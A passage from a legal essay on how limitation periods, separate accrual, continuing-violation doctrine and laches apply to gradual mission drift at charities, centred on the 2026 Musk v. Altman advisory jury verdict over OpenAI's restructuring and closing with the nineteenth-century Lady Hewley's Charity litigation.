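| Continuing violation | June 30, year thirteen | All ten | $100 million |

Under the first approach, every claim the donor has is barred, including her objection to a payment the board made six months earlier. The charity could give away its last $20 million over the next two years, and she could not challenge it. To prevent results like this, *Aryeh* rejected the first-step rule for recurring duties.

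Separate accrual lets her recover three payments for the charity and probably get an order blocking an eleventh. The company keeps the other $70 million. If she had sued at the end of year four, she would have recovered the same $30 million, but she would have lost only the first payment, and the order would have protected the remaining $80 million. From year four on, each year she waits means another $10 million she can't recover.

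A continuing violation would put the full $100 million at issue. A court might order the company to return it, or to give the charity a share of the company if the money is gone. The court would also have to examine decisions from ten years earlier, and the company would have to repay money it may have spent in good faith.

The table assumes that every payment was a separate breach, which is often the hardest thing to prove in a real drift. Suppose a court applied the rule from *Queen of Angels*, that a charity may not abandon its primary purpose, and decided that this charity did so when it had given away more than half its money. That happened with the seventh payment, and the three-year deadline passed on June 30 of year ten, so the donor is six months late. She could argue that the eighth, ninth and tenth payments each broke the duty again, but the charity would reply that it had already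 abandoned its purpose, so the later payments were not new breaches. If she had sued in year three, the court would have found that nothing unlawful had happened yet.

Separate accrual is therefore most useful when each step is plainly wrong, as each of Canon's overcharges allegedly was. If the steps are wrong only when taken together, a donor needs the continuing violation doctrine, which courts apply much less readily.

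The way the board makes its decisions can also change the result. Suppose that in year one it had signed a single contract to make all ten payments. The charity would then argue that it broke its duty once, by signing, and that the payments were only effects, like Ledbetter's paychecks. The donor could reply, citing *Aryeh*, that each payment was a separate misuse of restricted money, but her position on timing is weaker than if the board had voted every year. However, a $100 million contract signed openly on one day is harder to miss than drift spread over a decade.

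### Why an old restructuring can survive

The ten payments in the illustration are equal, but real restructurings tend to put the largest step first. If the charity had given the company $91 million in year one and $1 million in each of the next nine years, separate accrual would reach only $3 million. OpenAI's nonprofit also moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property early, after it created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The U.S. Supreme Court once described an old wrong that nobody challenged in time as "merely an unfortunate event in history which has no present legal consequences". A donor who sues after the largest step is too old to challenge can win on every recent step and still leave the structure as it was.

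Separate accrual can still defeat an old decision if the defendant has to keep acting on it. In *Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association v. City of La Habra* (2001), which *Aryeh* discusses, residents challenged a city tax after the deadline for attacking the ordinance itself had passed. The California Supreme Court let them sue because the city was still collecting the tax every month, and each collection was allegedly a new breach of state law. If they won, the city could no longer lawfully collect the tax, and the ordinance would be of little use to it.

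A company that received a charity's patents years ago is in a stronger position than the city was, because it can go on owning them without taking anything more from the charity. The donor would have to argue that the company commits a new wrong whenever it earns money from the patents, and the law on this is unsettled. In *Snapp & Associates v. Robertson* (2002), an insurance brokerage had allegedly taken another's client accounts and gone on collecting commissions from them. The California Court of Appeal held that the claims were too late because the taking was more than four years old. In *Aryeh*, the California Supreme Court noted that *Snapp* had not discussed continuous accrual and so did not settle whether the doctrine could apply. If a charity's early research became the basis of a valuable product, the later income may be worth far more than the research was when the charity gave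 it away.

A donor who wins only on recent steps can still get a useful remedy. A judge could order a charity to make its subsidiary pay a fair price for new research, or to publish work that a restricted gift is still funding. Such an order might make the structure less attractive to the people who profit from it, but it would not remove investors who bought their shares years earlier.

### The duty to keep watching

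Another way around an expired deadline is to find a duty that the defendant broke more recently. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Tibble v. Edison Int'l* (2015) began in 2007, when some members of the retirement plan at Edison International, a California energy company, sued the people who ran the plan. The plan offered six mutual funds at the prices that small investors pay, although a plan with billions of dollars could have had nearly identical funds for less. It had added three of the funds in 1999 and three in 2002. ERISA, the federal law on workplace retirement plans, allows six years to sue. The members won on the 2002 funds, but the trial court held that they were too late to challenge the choice of the 1999 funds.

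The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed. It worried that if keeping a fund counted as a new breach, the people running a plan today could be liable for choices made decades ago. It thought that only a significant change in circumstances could require them to look at the funds again.

The Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. Under trust law, a trustee must choose investments carefully and has a separate duty to keep monitoring them and remove the bad ones. If the trustees had failed to monitor the 1999 funds at some point in the six years before the suit, the members could sue over that failure, however old the original choice was. The court did not say what kind of review the trustees owed. As The National Law Review's *ERISA Fiduciaries Have Ongoing Duty to Monitor Trust Investments* points out, it also did not decide whether ERISA recognizes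 continuing violations. It had no need to, because the members could rely on a recent breach. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the defendants argued that the members had raised the monitoring point too late, but the judges rejected that argument.

Delaware's corporate court has applied separate accrual to claims that directors neglected a problem for years. In *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis* (2022), shareholders sued the directors and officers of AmerisourceBergen, a drug wholesaler, for ignoring warning signs about its opioid business. Lawyers call this a *Caremark* claim, after an earlier Delaware case on directors' duty to oversee their company. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster refused to dismiss the claims as untimely, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Assesses The Application Of Timeliness Principles To Caremark* (2023). He compared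 all three ways of dating a long-running wrong and chose separate accrual. He later dismissed the complaint because the shareholders had not shown why they could sue without first asking the board to act, and they appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court.

In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied *Collis* in a similar case about Walmart and again rejected the defense that the claims came too late. Some of those claims accused the directors of never setting up proper systems for reporting problems to them. A failure to act is hard to date, so the court treated each day without the systems as a separate violation, as Morris James's *Chancery Rules That Separate Accrual Periods Apply to an Information Systems Caremark* explains. The court saw this as a compromise. If the period ran once from the first day, directors who had neglected their duty for long enough would be safe. Treating the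 whole course of neglect as one wrong, however, would let shareholders sue over very old events.

These decisions matter for AI organizations because OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. But the decisions involved directors of AmerisourceBergen and Walmart who had allegedly ignored signs that their companies were breaking the law. A company that gives its public benefit less and less weight may be breaking no law, and *Collis* does not say that directors have the same duty to watch for that.

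### Whether staying on mission is a continuing duty

*Tibble* gives donors a promising argument, because a nonprofit that controls a company is in some ways like a trustee holding an investment. The company may have been a sensible way to pay for research in its first year but not in its eighth. If the board never asks whether the company still serves the charity's purpose, it has arguably breached a continuing duty, however old the original decision is.

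The comparison is weaker because a trustee can sell a bad mutual fund, but a board that has given outside investors a large part of its company may be unable to take it back. ERISA reflects this limit. For a failure to act, its six-year period runs from the last date on which the trustee "could have cured the breach". A donor relying on *Tibble* should therefore be able to name something the board could have done within the limitations period, such as blocking a new license or using its votes to replace a director.

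A duty to monitor is also easier to satisfy than a duty to stay on mission. A board that reviews its structure every year, takes advice and concludes in good faith that the company still serves the charity has probably done what *Tibble* requires, even if many donors disagree. Those donors usually object to what the organization has become, and a finding that the board should have monitored more carefully would not satisfy them.

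Whether an organization breaks a promise once or repeatedly depends largely on what it promised. If a charity promises a donor that it will publish all the research she pays for, it can break that promise with every paper it withholds. If it promises never to create a for-profit company, it breaks the promise on the day it creates one, and the company's continued existence looks more like an effect of that breach than a new one. One way to tell the two kinds of promise apart is to ask whether the charity could start keeping its word tomorrow without undoing anything it has already done. It could start publishing again while leaving the old papers secret, but it would have to get rid of the company to keep its other promise.

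Musk said he gave to OpenAI on two conditions, that it would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. On this test, claims under the two conditions might have different deadlines. Each new model that OpenAI kept closed could be a fresh breach of the first condition, if Musk proved that the condition existed and still applied after OpenAI had spent his money. The second is easier to treat as a promise that OpenAI broke once, when it moved its work into the subsidiary, although he could argue that each later deal with Microsoft broke it again.

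The pretrial order in *Musk v. Altman* did not address these questions. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, but he used the point to explain why he had not discovered the alleged fraud until 2023. Gonzalez Rogers treated it the same way. She cited *Aryeh* for the last-element rule and the discovery rule and did not discuss continuous accrual.

Fraud is the hardest claim to spread over several years. Canon argued that Aryeh was really complaining of a single deception, committed, if at all, when he signed the leases. The California Supreme Court said it might have agreed if he had complained only of that fraud. His complaint survived because he also called the monthly charges unfair, and Canon could have charged him unfairly without deceiving him. If a donor says only that the founders deceived her when she gave the money, the limitations period starts on that old date, and she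 will need the discovery rule to start it later. If she can also show that the charity misused her gift in later years, she may have a claim that is still in time even if the fraud claim is not.

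## Musk v. Altman: how the deadline decided the OpenAI case

Musk sued OpenAI in a California federal court on August 5, 2024. He eventually demanded up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains" and the removal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). OpenAI had been changing for about seven years by the time he filed, and the outcome depended on when he had known enough to sue.

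### How OpenAI changed between 2017 and 2023

Judge Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* of January 2026. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent up to September 2020.

In 2017 the founders came to believe building artificial general intelligence would take more money than they could raise in donations. Altman, Brockman and fellow founder Ilya Sutskever leaned toward adding a for-profit affiliate. On September 20, Musk wrote that he would stop paying until they firmly committed to the nonprofit, because otherwise he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member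 who worked for Musk.

Brockman was less certain in private. After a meeting with Musk that November, he wrote in his personal files that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) Musk learned of these notes only through the lawsuit.

Musk left the board on February 20, 2018, but agreed to keep donating and advising, and he paid almost $10 million more in rent over the next three years. Altman sent him a draft term sheet for a new company, OpenAI LP, on August 31, 2018, and a draft of the public announcement on March 6, 2019. Musk answered neither. OpenAI announced the company on March 11 as a "capped-profit" business, in which investors could earn returns up to a limit. It then moved all its employees, and "substantially all" of the intellectual property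 it had developed, from the nonprofit into the company.

On the day of the announcement, Musk asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in "the for-profit arm of OpenAI". He therefore knew the arm existed, but he may not have known what kind it was. Altman had told him that investors understood they should "never expect a profit", but OpenAI had set the cap on their returns "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the returns only after investors had received that much. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

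Microsoft then invested three times, on terms that the same order describes.

| | July 2019 | March 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Most that Microsoft could receive | $20 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion at first, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 |
| Rights to the technology | Exclusive right to commercialize one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make it open source | Wider commercial rights | Wider rights again |

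Musk made his last payment on September 14, 2020. That month, responding to reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, he wrote publicly that the deal seemed to be "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured" by Microsoft. He sued almost four years later.

### Why the judge sent the dispute to trial

In October 2025 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the undisputed facts allow only one result. It argued that Musk had discovered the alleged fraud either in 2017, when he first suspected his co-founders, or in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the 2017 date because Musk had received reassurances afterward.

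OpenAI relied on four events for the 2019 date. In February 2018, Musk himself suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". He then received the term sheet and the draft announcement, and in July 2019 Microsoft publicly announced its first investment. Musk replied that OpenAI had turned into a for-profit business gradually, so he could not have discovered the full extent of the change until 2023.

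Musk got to trial with this argument, which anyone challenging slow drift would want to make. At that stage the judge had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to him, an advantage he lost once the trial began. She concluded only that the two sides had competing accounts of what he knew, and did not hold that gradual change delays the deadline.

The claims also changed before the trial. In its motion, OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing to bring the charitable trust claim, an argument the judge rejected, and that no trust existed. It did not argue that this claim was late, so her rulings on timing concerned only fraud and unjust enrichment. On April 25, 2026, two days before the trial started, Musk dropped the fraud claims, according to the AI Law Wiki. The charitable trust claim became the center of the case, and OpenAI now argued that it was late too.

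Dropping the fraud claim helped Musk in one way, because a trustee can breach a trust without deceiving anyone. But a donor can more easily notice a breach that nobody hides. Brockman's notes also became less useful, since they were mainly evidence that the 2017 assurances were false. They were also limited as evidence of concealment, because Musk could see by March 2019 that OpenAI had formed a for-profit company after all.

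### Three claims and three cutoff dates

Each claim had its own cutoff date. If Musk knew or should have known before that date that he had a claim, he had sued too late. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* gives the limitation periods from the judge's jury instructions.

| Claim | Against | Date of suit | Period | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | August 5, 2024 | 3 years | August 5, 2021 |
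| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | August 5, 2024 | 2 years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust | Microsoft | November 14, 2024 | 3 years | November 14, 2021 |

Local News Matters gives the cutoff for the claim against Microsoft as November 14, 2021, in its description of the jury instructions, but as 2022 in a later paragraph. The earlier year is correct. It is three years before Musk sued Microsoft, and it matches the summary of the verdict form in MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). MLex gives August 2021 as the cutoff for both claims against OpenAI, although the two-year limitations period for unjust enrichment puts that claim's cutoff in August 2022.

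The differences between the three cutoff dates mattered little, because the first two Microsoft deals came before all of them and the third came after. Every claim was in time if Musk first had reason to sue in 2023, and late if he had reason to sue by the end of 2020. The trust claim was more than two years late if the time limit ran from the announcement of OpenAI LP, and less than a year late if it ran from his comments about GPT-3.

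### Musk's account of what he knew

Musk described doubts that grew over several years. In 2017 he suspected his co-founders, but he accepted their assurances and kept giving. In 2019 he learned about the company from messages describing its capped returns. In 2020 he complained in public. He said he realized only after the $10 billion Microsoft deal that Altman and Brockman had breached the trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) dates this realization to late 2022, while the pretrial order records his position as 2023. Either date would have made all his claims timely.

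Musk therefore had to explain why the first two Microsoft deals had not alarmed him. According to Local News Matters, he said they were not a problem from his perspective, but that in the third deal the defendants "stole the charity" and "looted the museum". His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, called the third deal a "horse of a different color" in his closing argument.

The third deal was much larger. Microsoft put in more than three times as much as in the first two combined, and the limit on its returns was going to grow. At 20 percent a year, a $60 billion limit passes $120 billion after four increases. A donor who had accepted a for-profit arm because its profits were capped could reasonably object to a cap that grew this quickly.

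It's harder to argue that the third deal, in 2023, was different in kind. It gave Microsoft the right to six times its investment at first, while the 2019 deal had given it the right to 20 times. The 2019 deal also went against Musk's alleged condition that OpenAI be open source, because it kept OpenAI from open-sourcing one of its models for a year. He may not have known that in 2019, but by September 2020 he had read about an exclusive license and called it the opposite of open. That comes close to a written statement that OpenAI had broken the openness condition.

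Musk had a better argument on his other condition, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. A nonprofit still controlled OpenAI after 2019, and he could have believed that the company served it. On this view, the breach came when investors' rights grew so extensive that the nonprofit had little real control, which plausibly happened in 2023.

The jury could not easily separate the two conditions. The verdict form had three questions about the limitations period, according to *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call* (Swift, 2026), so there was one for each claim. A juror who thought that Musk knew about the closed research in 2020 but learned only in 2023 that the nonprofit had lost control could not have expressed that view with a single yes or no. A single answer also left no room for separate accrual, which might have saved a claim over the 2023 deal alone. A donor who wants to rely on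 that doctrine should ask for a separate question about each transaction.

### The defense's evidence from 2018 to 2020

The defendants had the better documents on timing. They could show the jury that Altman had sent Musk the term sheet and the announcement, and that Musk had asked for a statement that he had no stake in the for-profit arm. Russell Cohen, who represented Microsoft, repeatedly cited Musk's September 2020 post about Microsoft capturing OpenAI, arguing that Musk knew enough to sue Microsoft when he wrote it.

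How the court described the wrong probably mattered as much as the documents. mutesatechlink's *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026) reports that the jurors had to consider whether Musk should have known, by the August 2021 cutoff, that OpenAI was starting a for-profit affiliate or using its resources for purposes outside its mission. Anyone who had read the March 2019 announcement knew about the affiliate. Had the question been when he should have known that OpenAI was giving Microsoft rights out of proportion to its investment, the announcement would have answered much less of it. The California Supreme Court faced a similar choice in *Fox*, where it refused to treat suspicion of a surgeon as suspicion of the company that made his stapler, though OpenAI's for-profit arm and its later deals with Microsoft are more closely related than the surgeon and the manufacturer were.

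Much of the trial was about who was lying. Molo told the jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants could not win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, answered that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman, and that nothing supported Musk. Attacking Altman's honesty could help Musk explain why he had waited to sue, because people may rely on a fiduciary's assurances. But jurors who distrusted Altman could still find that Musk had sued too late, since some of the strongest evidence on timing was in Musk's own words.

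### Money that OpenAI had already spent

The defendants also argued that Musk's claims rested on old donations, and that OpenAI had spent the money years before the cutoff, Law360 reports. This argument did not depend on what Musk knew.

A charitable trust needs property, and if that property was Musk's $38 million, OpenAI could misuse it only until the money was spent. Musk made his last payment in September 2020, for rent, and an organization normally spends rent money at once. On this reasoning, any misuse of the gifts was complete before August 2021, and the 2023 deal with Microsoft could not have breached the trust because none of Musk's money was left. Under this argument, the discovery rule could still apply, since a donor may find out late how a charity used a gift, but the donor could not treat a transaction made after the money was spent as the breach.

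Musk could answer that trust property can change its form. In the 1889 California case about a mother's fund, the trust survived when the defendants used the money to buy land. Musk's donations helped pay for research that produced intellectual property, which later became very valuable. If the trust covered that intellectual property, the trust still held property in 2023.

But OpenAI moved substantially all of that intellectual property into the company after forming it in 2019. If the trust covered the research, the transfer looks like the main breach, and it happened before the cutoff. Musk would then have needed the discovery rule, and he had some evidence for it, since nothing showed that Altman had told him how much OpenAI was transferring. He could also have argued that the trust extended to the nonprofit's stake in the company, so the 2023 deal harmed the trust again. Both arguments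 would have required him to trace his money through several changes of form. The $12.7 million he gave for rent is especially hard to trace because it paid for the use of an office and probably left no asset.

A promise about an organization's future conduct can still apply after the money is spent. But such a promise is normally a contract, and Musk had dropped his implied contract claim in October 2025.

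The verdict does not show whether the jurors accepted the spent-money argument. If other courts accept it, it will be a serious obstacle for donors to AI laboratories, because the laboratories spend most of what they receive on salaries and computing. A laboratory may spend a gift within two years but take ten to drift from its mission. Donors who endow something permanent are in a stronger position. In *L.B. Research*, the professorship still had its money when the university allegedly broke the conditions.

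### Why the early steps caused trouble for both sides

The defendants wanted to show that the early steps were important enough to put Musk on notice, but also that they were harmless. Local News Matters called this position delicate, though not completely contradictory.

OpenAI's lawyers largely avoided the difficulty by focusing on Musk's own plans. They argued that in 2017 and 2018 he had been willing to make OpenAI a for-profit if he controlled it. If so, he had known for years that the founders were considering a for-profit, which helped the defense argue that he sued too late. It also made it less likely that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, which helped on the merits. In an interview with The American Lawyer (2026), the defense lawyers said they had presented the argument to the jury for both purposes. The argument is stronger on the merits than on timing,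 because Musk could have known that the founders were considering a for-profit without knowing what they later transferred to it.

Microsoft's position seems odder. It argued that Musk could tell from public reports in 2020 that OpenAI was breaching a trust. It also argued that Microsoft, after extensive checks and with access to the contracts, had found no sign that his donations came with conditions. The law allows both arguments because it applies different tests. The deadline clock can start when a claimant should have been suspicious, but a company is liable for helping with a breach only if it actually knew about it.

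Microsoft's internal messages also both helped and hurt Musk's case. In March 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew of OpenAI's commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge saw this as evidence that Microsoft might have known of a breach. The message also suggests that donors did not yet know the plans, which helps Musk on the deadline. But it shows that an outsider who heard the plans could see the problem at once, and Musk received a term sheet five months later.

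Musk had a worse problem. To meet the deadline, he had to argue that neither the company's formation nor Microsoft's first $3 billion had given him a claim. But he also had to persuade the jury that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and much of the best evidence for that came from 2019, when the staff and intellectual property left the nonprofit. The more serious he made those events sound, the harder it was to explain why he had waited until 2024 to sue.

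These tensions were a greater risk for Musk than for the defendants. A defendant can argue that it did nothing wrong and that, even if it did, the plaintiff sued too late, and it wins if either argument succeeds. Musk had to win on both timing and the merits. He could also have argued in the alternative, for example that if the 2019 events were a breach, he had not known enough about them. But a jury is likely to trust a plaintiff less if he offers two versions of what he knew.

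### What the jury decided

The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge. Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to this in April 2026, and to trying liability before remedies, according to *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026).

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They answered "yes" to Question 1, on whether the charitable trust claim had missed the limitations period, and to Question 3, on the same issue for unjust enrichment. The form's instructions were then to skip everything else, according to Chakraborty in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own. She dismissed the claims orally,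 including the one against Microsoft, and said a short written ruling would follow. Law360 quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

Law360 also wrote that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI of breaching the trust, which overstates the result. The jurors found that Musk knew or should have known of any claim before the cutoff dates. They did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong, or even whether a trust existed. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" in March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. Her later order left that question to the trial.

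The jurors also skipped the claim against Microsoft, so they never decided whether Musk had sued the company in time or whether it had knowingly helped with a breach. They did not consider two other defenses, laches and unclean hands. Unclean hands can defeat a claim by someone who has behaved badly in the same matter, and OpenAI based that defense on Musk's attempts to hire its employees for a rival business.

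Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said of Altman and Brockman's alleged theft that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" He lost on a similar question of timing. His complaint is partly fair, because three weeks of evidence led to no finding on whether OpenAI had kept its promises. But the deadline was not a surprise. He had employed an OpenAI board member, received the plans before the public did, and had years to ask for the terms.

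### The appeal

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. A week later his lawyers were preparing the appeal, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). It is unclear whether they have filed it or asked Gonzalez Rogers to reconsider, or whether she has issued the written ruling she promised.

One reason for a delay may be that the lawsuit is not over. The judge divided the claims into two phases in 2025, and the trial covered only the first. The second includes Musk's claims of antitrust violations, unfair competition and false advertising, and OpenAI's counterclaims against him. Under Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party normally can't appeal a decision on some claims while others remain, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on the ones she has decided. Swift and Wilts (2026) reported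 in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk won an order in July 2026 that could lead to the court considering the antitrust claims. They noted that Gonzalez Rogers was skeptical of those claims.

Because the jury was advisory, the Ninth Circuit would review the judge's own decision rather than the jury's verdict. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). Rule 52 requires the judge to state her findings of fact and her legal conclusions separately, even when she has used an advisory jury, so a very short ruling could give Musk something to challenge.

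An appeals court sets aside a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly erroneous. What Musk knew in 2019 and 2020 is a question of fact, and the emails and the post about Microsoft make a finding against him hard to overturn. He has a better chance on questions of law, which the Ninth Circuit decides afresh. He could argue that the court defined the wrong too broadly, or that it should have treated the 2023 deal as a separate breach.

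Musk could also argue that the deadline for a private claim for breach of a charitable trust is four years instead of three, if his lawyers raised the point at trial. The cutoff would then move back to August 5, 2020, a month before he wrote that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. The defendants would have to show that he should have known of his claim from the events of 2018 and 2019 alone.

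## Laches and long acceptance of a changed mission

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* never reached laches, OpenAI's other defense based on delay. A defendant who raises laches must prove that the claimant knew of the claim, that she waited unreasonably long to bring it, and that the delay caused the defendant harm, known as prejudice.

Laches belongs to equity, the branch of law in which judges enforce trusts and order people to do things or stop doing them. A judge applying laches asks why the claimant waited and what changed in the meantime, while applying a limitations period mainly requires two dates. In *Whittington v. Dragon Group* (2009), Justice Holland wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that a one-month delay can be unreasonable and that a court might excuse a much longer one.

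A related defense, acquiescence, depends on apparent approval. Suppose a donor learns that her charity has formed a company, complains, and then joins the company's advisory board and gives another $1 million. She may lose her claim within months, because the charity could fairly conclude that she had accepted the change. In Delaware the charity would not have to prove that her delay harmed it. Long silence can support either laches or acquiescence, but acquiescence is a particular risk for loyal donors because each new gift looks like approval of the changed charity. The donor can answer that she approved only what she knew about. If she accepted a company that capped its investors' profits, she did not also accept a later decision to raise the cap.

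### How Delaware courts measure the delay

The Delaware Court of Chancery applies laches whenever either the claim or the remedy is equitable. It applies the statute of limitations strictly only when both are legal, as in an ordinary contract claim for damages. Sheppard and Epstein's *The Court of Chancery's Approach To Laches and Statutes of Limitations* explains that the distinction often makes little difference, because the court begins with the limitations period for the most similar legal claim and presumes that a suit filed after it is unreasonably late. In the paper's main example, an investor in the drug company Sinovac sued in 2023 over a takeover defense the board had used in 2019. The court borrowed a three-year limitations period and dismissed the case.

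The outcome can depend on which claim the court considers most similar. Frank Whittington settled a dispute with his siblings in 2001 on terms that promised him a share of a family company. By the summer of 2003 he knew they did not consider him a member, and he sued on July 20, 2006. The Court of Chancery borrowed a three-year period, which made him late by a few months at most. The Delaware Supreme Court said the right period was twenty years and sent the case back.

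Courts can also depart from the borrowed period in unusual circumstances. In *Levey v. Brownstone Asset Management, LP*, a part-owner of two investment firms left in January 2006 and claimed his capital in a lawsuit the following month. He demanded it again by letter in 2007 and then went to arbitration, because a federal court had ruled that the firms must arbitrate. The arbitrators turned the case away in June 2008. He sued in Delaware in August 2010, more than six months after a three-year period had run out.

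The Delaware Supreme Court let him continue. It asked whether he had pursued the claim before the period ended, whether an unforeseeable change in anyone's circumstances or another court's ruling had delayed him, whether the defendants had known of the earlier proceedings, and whether the claim was genuinely open to dispute. Every answer favored him except the one about changed circumstances.

A donor who has quietly watched a charity drift could probably satisfy only the last of these tests. A donor who had complained would do somewhat better, because the court counted Levey's letter as pursuing his claim. But a letter of complaint could hurt her under a limitations statute by showing that she already suspected a breach. A letter alone is also unlikely to be enough, because Levey had spent much of the time in front of a court or an arbitration panel as well.

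The Court of Chancery can also give a claimant less than the statutory period if she should have acted faster and her delay threatened to harm the defendant. A donor who knows that a charity will sign a large investment deal in March may therefore have less than three years to object.

Waiting for the last step before suing is also risky. In *Carbaugh v. Woods on Herring Creek*, a local association took over a utility system in 2004, the system passed to Sussex County in 2008, and the county made it part of a new sewer district in July 2011. The Carbaughs, who had lent $250,000, sued within two years of the last step and said that their claim against the county had arisen only then. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the laches defense. When a mission drifts, a defendant can point to many earlier dates when the claim could have arisen, and a court may find that the latest event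 continued an arrangement the claimant had known about for years.

### Why the harm of undoing a change grows

Suppose a nonprofit laboratory licenses its research to a new company. In the first year the company has ten employees and no outside investors, so a judge could cancel the license without hurting many people. By the fourth year investors have put in $300 million and other businesses have built products on the technology. By the eighth, thousands of employees own shares, and some early investors have sold theirs to people who had nothing to do with the original deal. A donor's objection to the license may be as strong as it was in the first year, but canceling it would now do far more harm.

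People also rely on sudden conversions, such as the sale of a hospital, but an opponent can ask for an order before the sale closes, when nobody has yet relied on it. In a slow drift, investors and employees often rely on the early steps before those steps add up to a breach. A donor who sues in the first year has a weak case on the merits, and if she waits until the case is strong, the defendant can point to what people have built since.

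Strictly, the delay has to harm the defendant, and an employee or investor may not be a defendant. Delaware's test is probably broad enough to include harm to them anyway. It covers an adverse change in "the condition or relations of the property or the parties", and a company that has promised shares to thousands of people has new relations with all of them.

Two limits on this argument help claimants. First, a defendant that spends more money after learning of an objection may do so at its own risk. Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Rules Upon Breach of Non-Competition and Non-Solicitation Claims* describes a case in which a company, Heartland, kept investing in a competing business relationship after learning that its contract partner objected. The court would not count that spending in Heartland's favor. Second, investors in an organization with a public mission can read its charter before they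 invest. A judge may have less sympathy for a fund that knew about the mission and bet that nobody would enforce it than for an engineer who took a job.

Delay can also destroy evidence. In *Hudak v. Procek*, a woman sued in 1996 to undo a land transaction from 1978, and the court discussed the deaths of the main participants as a form of prejudice. Lost evidence matters especially in mission cases, which often depend on what a few founders meant when they wrote a short, aspirational document.

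Courts still apply laches regularly. In June 2026 the Court of Chancery upheld a laches defense after a trial over a piece of land, in *Van Horn v. Townsend Real Estate & Business Development 315/317 Land Trust* (2026). The judge quoted the old maxim that equity aids the vigilant and not "those who slumber on their rights".

### Lady Hewley's Charity

English judges once reversed a drift in mission that had lasted most of a century. Sarah Hewley, a rich widow in York, set up a trust in 1705 to support, among others, "poor and godly preachers for the time being of Christ's holy gospel". Her trustees were Presbyterian Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England). Over the eighteenth century many English Presbyterians gave up the doctrine of the Trinity and became Unitarians. By 1800 all the trustees were Unitarians, and so were most of the Presbyterian ministers the trust supported.

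*The History of the Litigation and Legislation Respecting Presbyterian Chapels and Charities* is the fullest history of the dispute. Its author, James, was an attorney and an Independent (a Congregationalist) who wrote openly for the side that had brought the suit. By his account, a speech at a public dinner in Manchester in the 1820s set off the controversy. The attorney general declined to bring the case himself, so a group of Independents sued in his name in June 1831. Courts ruled against the Unitarian trustees at every stage, and the House of Lords confirmed the result in August 1842, in a case usually called *Shore v. Wilson*. The new board had three Congregationalists, three orthodox Presbyterians and a Baptist.

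The trustees could not use their decades in charge as a defense, because under the rule James describes, no length of time barred a suit over the breach of a charitable trust. The judges reversed the change even though it had no single date and happened under trustees who were probably sincere, which is the best historical evidence that courts can undo slow drift.

But the suit was very expensive. The judges had to work out what a woman who died in 1710 had meant by "godly preachers", and they disagreed about whether they could consider evidence outside her deeds. The parties produced her will, family papers and a catechism. Even after the House of Lords ruled, the Independents and the Presbyterians kept fighting over which of them should benefit. In an earlier suit over a chapel in Wolverhampton, the courts also ruled against the Unitarians. Somebody mortgaged the chapel to pay the costs,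 the lender foreclosed, and the building ended up with the Church of England, an outcome neither side had wanted.

### Twenty-five years in a chapel

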